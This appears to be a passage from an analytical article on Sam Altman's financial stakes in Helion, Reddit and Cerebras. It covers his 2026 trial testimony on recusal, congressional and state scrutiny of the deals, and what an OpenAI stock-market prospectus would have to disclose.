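Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021. He confirmed in court that he owned about a third of it, and he chaired its board until March 2026. He also testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, so for years he was looking for electricity for OpenAI while chairing a company that hoped to sell it.

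In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 and another in March 2026. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. He added that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the agreement only gave it the chance to do so later. He knew about the 2026 agreement but said he wasn't familiar with its details.

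When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Before he stepped aside, he had influenced the outcome by bringing Helion to the board and recommending it.

In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee cited an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed a larger deal, in which OpenAI would invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. This investment by the company he ran would have raised the paper value of Altman's stake from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion. He could not have turned all of that into cash, because Helion has no revenue and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce commercial power. The deal does not seem to have gone through.

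The letter also repeats the Journal's account that some OpenAI staff were "unnerved" by the proposal and stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss it, because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Even if a chief executive recuses himself, the employees who assess the deal still work for him and know what he wants.

Some of Altman's senior colleagues may not be fully independent either. Greg Brockman disclosed during the trial that he held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. It is unclear whether those startups include Helion, or whether Brockman had any part in the Helion decisions.

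Altman can reasonably argue that OpenAI might have wanted to work with Helion anyway. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant, starting in 2028. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its choice isn't fully independent evidence, but it would have had little reason to sign a power contract just to please Altman. He was also interested in fusion before OpenAI had anything to sell.

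A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board so that the companies could explore working together. He no longer had a vote on the board, but he kept his Helion shares and could still profit from any deal.

### Reddit

Altman was one of Reddit's largest shareholders when it prepared to go public in early 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024) reported that entities connected to him held 8.7% of the company, or about 12.2 million shares. The shares were worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading that March.

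Two months later, OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman's stake in Reddit was already public, and Counts and Ghaffary (2024) reported it alongside the deal in *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit’s largest investors*.

Altman took part in these negotiations, and Molo told him he had an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal had come out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. He added that other people were in the room and that the board kept the right to approve any final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal".

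Recusal normally means staying out of a decision, but Altman helped negotiate the Reddit deal. Board approval was still a safeguard, because the directors could have rejected a bad deal. But they would have found it harder to tell whether a negotiator with no Reddit shares would have got a lower price.

His gain from the deal is hard to estimate. An 8.7% share of $200 million in revenue is about $17 million, but the effect on Reddit's share price could have been larger, since every extra dollar per share added $12.2 million to the value of his stake. By October 2024 the shares had reached $114, and Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman’s decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion*, valued his stake at about $1.4 billion. Confino attributed the increase to a rally after strong quarterly results, so the OpenAI deal shouldn't be credited with all of it.

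Sources differ on whether Altman still owns these shares. According to Reuters, the document shown in court showed him selling his stake by the end of 2025. But articles from August 2026 still list him as owning 12.2 million shares. One of them, carried by the trading platform Webull, took the figure from the 2024 filings.

Reddit's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a shareholder document filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shows that the August figure is out of date. Reddit had to list every holder it knew to own more than 5% of either of its two main classes of stock. On 31 March 2026 there were 141.9 million Class A shares and 50.5 million Class B shares, so someone could own at most about 7.1 million Class A and 2.5 million Class B shares, or 9.6 million in total, without being listed. Altman isn't listed, although a holding of 12.2 million shares would have required it however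 he divided them between the classes.

The filing doesn't rule out a smaller holding, so the evidence that he sold all his Reddit shares comes from the court document. If the document is right, he no longer gains when OpenAI does business with Reddit. But he owned the shares when he negotiated the 2024 deal, and any profit it brought him is now in cash.

### Cerebras

Molo also questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal between OpenAI and Cerebras. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists it alongside Stripe and Helion among the dealings Musk's lawyers used to attack Altman's credibility. The contract was 50 times the size of the Reddit deal, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025.

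Even if the contract had made Cerebras ten times as valuable, Altman would have gained about $29 million, which is less than 1% of his wealth. He is unlikely to have committed OpenAI to spend $10 billion for that reason, and OpenAI clearly needs chips. His general defence, that he recuses himself from key discussions, matters less here because he had so little to gain.

Lists of Altman's conflicts can mislead if they rank deals by contract size. He stood to gain hundreds of times as much from the proposed Helion investment as from the Cerebras deal, although the Helion investment was one-twentieth the size.

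### What the jury decided

The trial did not settle whether Altman had used OpenAI to enrich himself. On 18 May 2026, the jury advising Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline, called the statute of limitations. A claim brought after that deadline fails even if the accusations are true.

A verdict on the merits might not have settled the question either. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, explains that Musk had two claims left, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Both were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission and profited from doing so. Molo used the outside holdings to support those claims, but nobody asked the jury to decide whether the Helion or Reddit deals were fair to OpenAI.

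Musk had reasons to make Altman look bad, since he competes with OpenAI and wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and make the defendants hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. But the most useful evidence on conflicts of interest came from Altman's own testimony and financial disclosures, so it doesn't depend on Musk's credibility.

### Congress and the states

The House Oversight Committee had opened its own inquiry four days before Altman testified. In a letter dated 8 May, its chairman, James Comer, wrote that the committee was looking into whether nonprofits' money was being used to inflate the value of startups in which their executives had invested. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on how it identifies and prevents conflicts of interest, and all its documents since 2015 about its conflict policies and the OpenAI committee that applies them.

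OpenAI's new board created that committee, an audit committee, after Altman's return in November 2023 to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers. The old board had also worried about such conflicts. Comer quoted the Journal's report that the directors knew so little about Altman's investments that it was "impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Comer presented this as a reason for Altman's firing, although OpenAI did not mention it when it announced the firing. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of how the committee works, so outsiders can't check whether it reviewed the Helion proposal or what it decided.

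Comer's concern about charitable donations only partly applies to the Helion proposal. The $500 million would presumably have come from OpenAI's business, which gets its money from investors and customers. But the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the business, so it would still have borne part of any loss.

On 12 May, the day Altman testified, ten Republican attorneys general wrote to ask the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's filings especially strictly if the company tried to go public. They represented Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their accusation that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest".

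Their argument concerned state retirement funds, many of which invest in pooled funds that hold shares in most large companies. If those pooled funds added OpenAI, the states would become "forced buyers", according to the letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The states couldn't avoid the stock just because they distrusted its chief executive, so they wanted his conflicts on the public record first.

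The attorneys general relied on reported dealings and had not themselves proved self-dealing. The SEC declined to comment on their letter. Neither the SEC nor the House committee seems to have published findings by early December 2026.

### What a stock market listing would reveal

To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company must file an S-1 with the SEC, a registration statement that includes the prospectus for investors. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially and had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A confidential filing lets the SEC's staff review the document before it becomes public. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments.

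The prospectus must describe what the SEC calls related-party transactions. Under the basic test in Reddit's proxy statement, a deal counts if it is worth more than $120,000 and a director, an executive, an owner of more than 5% of the company's stock or a close relative of one of them has a "direct or indirect material interest" in it. The company must name the person and explain the interest, including its approximate dollar value. A prospectus has to cover the last three financial years, so one published in 2027 would still include deals from 2024.

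OpenAI would almost certainly have to describe its agreements with Helion. It might be able to leave out some others, because SEC rules generally exempt an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company. Altman owned 8.7% of Reddit, so its 2024 deal with OpenAI could be exempt even though his shares were worth over $600 million at the time. His stake in Cerebras would almost certainly be exempt too. The attorneys general wanted conflicts of interest and material relationships on the public record, which could mean disclosing more than the SEC rules require.

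Investors will have to wait for OpenAI's S-1. In September 2026 Altman ruled out going public that year, telling Fortune's editor that OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and on how the industry and governments could work together. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives 2027 as the new target. OpenAI has to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, but never has to publish it if the company stays private.
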